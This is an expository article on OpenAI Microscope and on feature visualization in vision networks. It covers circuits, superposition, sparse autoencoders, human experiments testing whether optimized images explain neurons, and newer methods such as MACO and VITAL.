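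It isn't clear how many models Microscope had at launch, because OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in its first sentence and nine further down, and doesn't list them. InfoQ (2020) and Synced reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) reported nine, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2. The collection held millions of images, which anyone could reuse under a Creative Commons licence.

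OpenAI gave three reasons for publishing pictures that researchers could make themselves with Lucid. First, looking up a unit took seconds, while generating its picture took minutes. Second, every unit had its own link, so researchers could immediately inspect a unit discussed by others and be sure which network it came from (OpenAI notes that there are five versions of InceptionV1). Third, visualizing whole networks can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which not every research group can afford.

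### Cars, dogs and blurred backgrounds

OpenAI's interpretability team used Microscope in the Circuits thread, a series of *Distill* articles that began a month before the site opened. The team aimed to explain how a network computes its features from simpler ones. A circuit here is a small set of features and the weights that connect them.

OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a car detector, 4c:447, which is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. With Microscope, a reader could open the pages for all three units and judge whether the labels fit. To establish that the car detector is built from the other two, one also has to look at the weights. In a convolutional layer's grid of weights, a positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one when it appears at that position. Olah and colleagues found that the car detector is excited by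 windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom, as they are arranged on a car.

Feature visualizations also helped researchers keep track of hundreds of channels. The Circuits team compared them to variable names in a computer program, because each one replaces an arbitrary number with a meaningful symbol but isn't expected to describe everything the neuron does. This comparison fits the evidence better than treating the picture as a definition. Like a variable name, a picture can still mislead, so it needs to be checked against the network.

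High-low frequency detectors are the main discovery that OpenAI credits to fast browsing. These channels, in InceptionV1's early layers, respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other. Nobody on the team had expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that curve detectors, by contrast, were already known from the visual cortex of animals. High-low frequency detectors probably exist because photographs often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, so a change in detail helps the network find the object's edge.

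Olah and colleagues list seven ways to test such an interpretation. Microscope supplied material for the first few: feature visualizations, dataset examples and responses to synthetic images. The others require more work:

- rotating real examples to see whether the next detector in the family takes over
- reading the feature's algorithm from the weights
- checking what later layers use the feature for
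- setting the weights by hand to rebuild the detector

Curve detectors passed all seven tests. Olah and colleagues also found curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. This suggests that different networks learn some of the same features, although they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

The car circuit becomes harder to follow in the next layer because the network no longer keeps a separate car detector. It spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. This probably saves space, because a layer with n channels has only n exactly perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The network can store a feature in each of them if the features rarely occur together. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the overlap causes the network little confusion,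 but it makes circuits much harder for people to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

One later approach to superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning even where the channels have several. Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in 2024, and further work in 2025 used it to revisit branch specialization, which Voss and colleagues had described in the Circuits thread in 2021. Some InceptionV1 layers split into parallel branches, and related features tend to gather in one of them. According to the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*, all 30 curve-related features in mixed3b are in one of that layer's four branches.

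### CLIP and its multimodal neurons

OpenAI later added CLIP to Microscope. This network learned from pictures and their captions rather than from a fixed list of classes. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to the same idea in different forms, such as a photograph of a person, a drawing of them and their written name. The researchers compared these neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to one famous person.

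Fortune (2021) reported that many of CLIP's neurons fired for several different categories, and that some concepts had no neuron. CLIP could recognize photographs of San Francisco, and often the neighbourhood, yet the researchers found no neuron for "San Francisco", "California" or even "city". OpenAI believed that the network stored this information "in a more exotic way". If the information is spread over many channels, it would be hard to find on a website with one page per channel.

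### The end of the site and its replacements

OpenAI Microscope appears to have gone offline by the summer of 2025. An anonymous, undated explainer describes the site as working, with 13 models, including a version of CLIP. CLIP came out in 2021, so OpenAI was still adding models in that year or later. The explainer mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from late 2022 at the earliest. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis from August 2025, Bocini (2025) calls the original tool unavailable and describes this as a serious problem for reproducing earlier research. Neither source gives the date when the site closed or when OpenAI last updated it.

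The loss matters because the *Distill* articles relied on those links. Anyone can still check a claim about 4c:447 by running InceptionV1, but this involves the waiting and computation that Microscope had made unnecessary.

Bocini rebuilt part of the site for the version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues had studied, in order to choose and inspect neurons for an experiment with human participants. The new browser covers the 2,560 channels of one late layer. For each channel, it shows the 100 ImageNet images that activate it most, a heatmap of where it responds, statistics on its activations and a picture made with Lucid, which had been archived by then. Channel 479, for example, responds to Arabic script, and channel 355 to puppies.

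Devkar has also built a browser for InceptionV1, the network at the centre of the Circuits thread, covering 5,804 channels. Each page, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, has room for an optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs with the highest activations, along with a crop of the region that triggered each response. According to a note on the page, these are evidence and not definitive labels. Together, the two browsers restore the networks discussed in OpenAI's best-known articles, but not the side-by-side collection of different models that OpenAI considered Microscope's main value.

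Similar websites now exist for language models. Neuroscope shows the passages of text that most activate each neuron in several models, and Neuronpedia lets users browse neurons and the features that sparse autoencoders find. Both depend mainly on examples from real text. Gradient ascent is harder to use on text than on images because text consists of separate words or word pieces, with no intermediate steps like those between two shades of grey. OpenAI also tried to automate the labelling of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, it used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and then score how well each one matched the neuron's behaviour. OpenAI published all the explanations and described them as imperfect.

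## Whether the images show what a neuron does: experiments and improved methods

If a picture explains what a channel detects, it should help people predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test this for channels in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used InceptionV1 and generated images with the method and channel objective from *Feature Visualization*.

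### Choosing the more activating photograph

In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. Between them were two new photographs from ImageNet, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant had to pick the one that activates the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. The channels came from many layers and all four kinds of branch in the network.

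Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with optimized reference images and in 92 ± 2 percent with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 percent correct for optimized images and 91 percent for photographs. So people can learn something about a channel from optimized images, but they learn more from photographs in the dataset, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

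Photographs still beat optimized images in several variations of the experiment. People with experience of vision networks did no better than others. Channels picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a single photograph beat a single optimized image, by 73 percent to 64 percent. Participants' opinions of the optimized images varied widely, and a few found them exhausting to understand.

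One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but their task does not test the main advantage claimed for optimization, which is separating the features that cause a response from those that merely accompany them. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs will pick the dog over the teapot without knowing whether the eyes or the whole face matter.

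People can also solve this task partly by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two newer networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. In one test, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each channel's range, which carry almost no information about the channel. Accuracy was still 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the transformer, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because participants could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the two answers. This inflates the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the photographs' lead, since Borowski and colleagues found the same lead when they left out the weakly activating images.

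### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that should be easier for people who know what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square covered the area where this reduced the activation most, and in the other, the area where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If optimized images show that a channel responds to eyes rather than faces, people who have seen them should be able to tell which copy has the important part covered.

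The experiments involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five conditions of the main test, and channels from nine layers. The results were:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 60 ± 3% |
| optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | between 66 and 67% on average |

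Every kind of reference helped a little, and no kind was significantly better than another. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives the right answer 63 percent of the time, without any references. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

This result is stronger evidence against the claimed advantage of optimization than the result of the first task, because the advantage should have appeared here. The test is fairly insensitive, though. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover an eye and leave the rest of the face visible, and in some pairs the two copies activated the channel almost equally. Participants tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. A small advantage for optimized images could therefore have gone unnoticed,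 though probably not a large one.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which Olah and his co-authors had refined their method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether larger or newer networks are easier to understand. They ran the two-photograph task on 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1. Some of the networks had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

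With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 percent for every network, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both. They left out optimized images for the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. For the other networks, they adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term so that settings chosen for InceptionV1 would not disadvantage the rest. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave much more useful optimized images than an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still better.

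The small differences between networks are hard to interpret because people can score above chance by elimination, and this is easier for some networks than for others. In the 2023 data, people scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer. But when Colin and colleagues compared each score with the baseline from their control experiment, the transformer ranked higher, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

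In a harder version of the task, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the photographs at the very ends of a unit's range with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation for the stronger image. They tried this on two versions of ResNet-50. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Both kinds of reference image therefore show mainly what triggers a unit's strongest responses. A person who has learned to recognize what triggers those responses may still be unable to predict how the unit will respond to a less extreme photograph.

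### Does combining the evidence help?

Researchers who use feature visualizations can reply that they never meant to rely on the images alone. The Circuits team compared its pictures to variable names and also examined photographs, weights and responses to artificial shapes. The participants in these experiments could not make those other checks; they had a handful of images and, in the occlusion test, took between four and nine seconds per answer.

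The occlusion test included a mixed condition that is relevant to this reply. Five photographs combined with four optimized images did no better than nine photographs. But the optimized images replaced four of the photographs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from having full sets of both. The test also didn't combine pictures with weights, as the Circuits findings do.

The reply is a good defence of conclusions such as the existence of curve detectors, which passed tests that don't involve optimized images, but a weaker defence of the images themselves. If the other evidence is enough to establish what a neuron does, the optimized image only suggests what to test, and a page of dataset examples might have suggested the same thing. High-low frequency detectors show that such suggestions can be valuable, but nobody has measured how often researchers find something with optimized images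 that they would have missed with photographs.

### How the network processes the pictures

Another way to test a visualization is to check whether the network processes it like the photographs it is supposed to explain. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone who controls a network can alter it to produce misleading visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They then examined an unaltered InceptionV1.

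The researchers made an optimized image for each unit in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If the image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same channels on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. For every layer, the researchers ranked the activations produced by each input from strongest to weakest and calculated how similar the rankings for two inputs were. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

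In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored near 0, meaning that the image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept low scores in the earliest layers, because an optimized image may have different edges and textures from a photograph. But the low scores continue into layers that are thought to detect parts of objects. The network apparently processes the two kinds of input in partly different ways, even though it reaches the same answer for both.

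This finding concerns a normal trained network, but it covers only the class units and one way of making the images. The channels in the Circuits articles are in earlier layers, where the mismatch might be smaller. The same check would be difficult to run on them because nobody knows in advance which photographs a channel in the middle of the network should respond to.

### What the strongest image can guarantee

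Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a perfect visualization could prove. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation for a picture x. Suppose that a researcher knows exactly which pictures give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, f_max and f_min. The researcher now has to predict f for a new picture. One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than

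(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem is that no way of predicting activations from the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error if the researcher knows only that a neural network computes f. For any such f, there is another network with the same two extreme pictures and the same two values whose activation on some input differs from the prediction by at least this much. The researcher cannot even be sure whether a new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

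An example with only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), shows why. Take the functions

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.99 x₁ + 0.01 x₂
g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01 x₁ + 0.99 x₂

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. The extreme pictures show which way to change each pixel but not how much each one matters. The guarantee returns only under strong assumptions, such as that f is a straight line in a single variable. A researcher who knows that f changes very slowly from one picture to the next can at least tell which extreme a new picture is closer to.

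This worst-case result proves that a misleading network exists, not that ordinary training tends to produce one. The 82 percent accuracy in the first experiment is evidence that InceptionV1's optimized images are usually informative about its strongest responses. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only the two extremes, whereas dataset examples supply the activations of many other images. Still, the theorem shows that an optimized image is not proof of what a neuron does, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend such images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

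### MACO: keeping the frequencies natural

Some of the poor results might be due to the quality of the images rather than the idea of optimizing them. Lucid's method often produces unreadable pictures on networks much deeper than InceptionV1. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that pictures made this way for a vision transformer contain far more fine detail than photographs, even though Lucid's Fourier coordinates favour broad shapes.

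Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the strength of every wave. Lucid lets the optimizer change both a wave's strength (its magnitude) and its position (its phase). MACO sets the magnitudes r to their averages over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) )

This halves the number of values to optimize and loses little of what people use to recognize objects, since they rely mainly on phase. MACO also needs only two random alterations at each step, cropping and added noise, while the Lucid-style method it was compared with used ten.

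Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on 174 people with a version of the occlusion task, using the class units of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). People who saw MACO's pictures were correct significantly more often than people who saw Lucid-style ones. The Lucid-style group did not do significantly better than a group that saw no pictures. No group saw dataset examples in place of the generated pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help people as much as dataset examples do.

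The only thing MACO takes from photographs is one set of average magnitudes, which is the same for every neuron. Like the simple statistics behind Lucid's images, these averages cannot add an arm or a dog's ear to a picture. But they can hide patterns that a network relies on. Fel and colleagues point out that such patterns may have frequencies unlike those of natural images, in which case an accurate picture would have to look unnatural.

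### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves further from Lucid by looking for a picture that produces activations like those of real reference images, rather than one that maximizes activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.

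For each channel in a few chosen layers, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions by size and compares them with the sorted activations of the references. If z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest value for the generated picture and r₍ᵢ₎ is the average i-th largest value for the references, the error for one channel with n positions is

(1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)², summed over all ranks i

The optimizer reduces the total over all these channels, plus small penalties for noise. Sorting discards where each activation occurred, so the picture need not match the layout of any photograph. The method also discourages the repetition typical of Lucid's images, because a picture with a dozen dog heads would have too many high values in the dog-head channels.

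Görgün and colleagues made pictures for ImageNet classes and checked whether ResNet50, the network under study, assigned them to the intended class. They also gave the pictures to CLIP, which was not used to make them. The comparison below includes DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score and also matches statistics of the network's activations.

| Pictures | ResNet50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class |
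|---|---|---|
| Lucid-style Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

ResNet50's results on VITAL's pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the network will naturally classify a picture as a goldfish if the picture reproduces the late activations of goldfish photographs. CLIP's results are a more independent test, and they show that VITAL's pictures are nearly as recognizable as photographs. But a picture can be recognizable as a goldfish without showing what ResNet50 uses to identify one.

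The same distinction applies to the study with 58 participants, which had three parts. People rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture fitted the name of its class, then rated how well a picture for an inner neuron fitted the photographs that activate it most. In the last part, they described a picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL did best in all three. The second part favours VITAL because it builds its pictures to match such photographs. The free descriptions are a fairer test, and their median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. People did not have to predict what a neuron would do in any of the three parts.

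Reference images bring back much of the problem with strong priors. If the reference photographs for "dumbbell" mostly showed weightlifters, VITAL would tend to produce images with arms even if the class score didn't depend on them. Görgün and colleagues themselves object to learned generators for much the same reason.

For inner neurons, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron, so that grass behind a bird should not end up in the picture for a beak detector. This works only as well as the estimate, which is a form of attribution and shares its weaknesses. VITAL is probably better for illustrating a finding that other evidence supports, and Lucid or MACO for looking for an unexpected cause. For an inner neuron, VITAL also needs the most activating photographs before it can start, so the most useful next test would be to compare its images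 with simply showing people those photographs.

### Naming what a neuron detects

Bocini also asked 110 people to type two words for the main content of each image they saw. The images included clean photographs, photographs altered by noise, scrambling or small adversarial changes, and DeepDream images optimized for each of ten CLIP neurons. All ten neurons distinguish their concept from other things almost perfectly in ordinary photographs.

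One of the neurons responds to pictures of Donald Trump. Participants recognized Trump in about 65 percent of the altered photographs but in none of the DeepDream images, even though those images activated the neuron more strongly than any photograph did. In general, participants also agreed with each other much less about DeepDream images than about the other kinds.

Bocini made these images with a DeepDream procedure rather than Lucid. It ran for thousands of steps with little restraint beyond small random shifts. Bocini also made Lucid images of the same neurons for the browser but did not test them on people, and notes that the Lucid images are usually easier to interpret and activate the neurons less. The experiment confirms that very high activation doesn't make a picture meaningful to people, but it doesn't measure how well Lucid's restrictions on the search work.

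The new tests by Colin and colleagues give participants more information. They studied six vision transformers and tested features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature responded. Participants then either clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people.

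On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network. So people can learn a good deal about where a feature occurs from the MACO picture, photographs and heatmaps together. The study can't show how much the MACO picture contributed, because every participant also had the other two. The results also give a reason to distrust people's sense that they have understood a feature. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, yet their clicks were least accurate for that network and their descriptions agreed least with one another.
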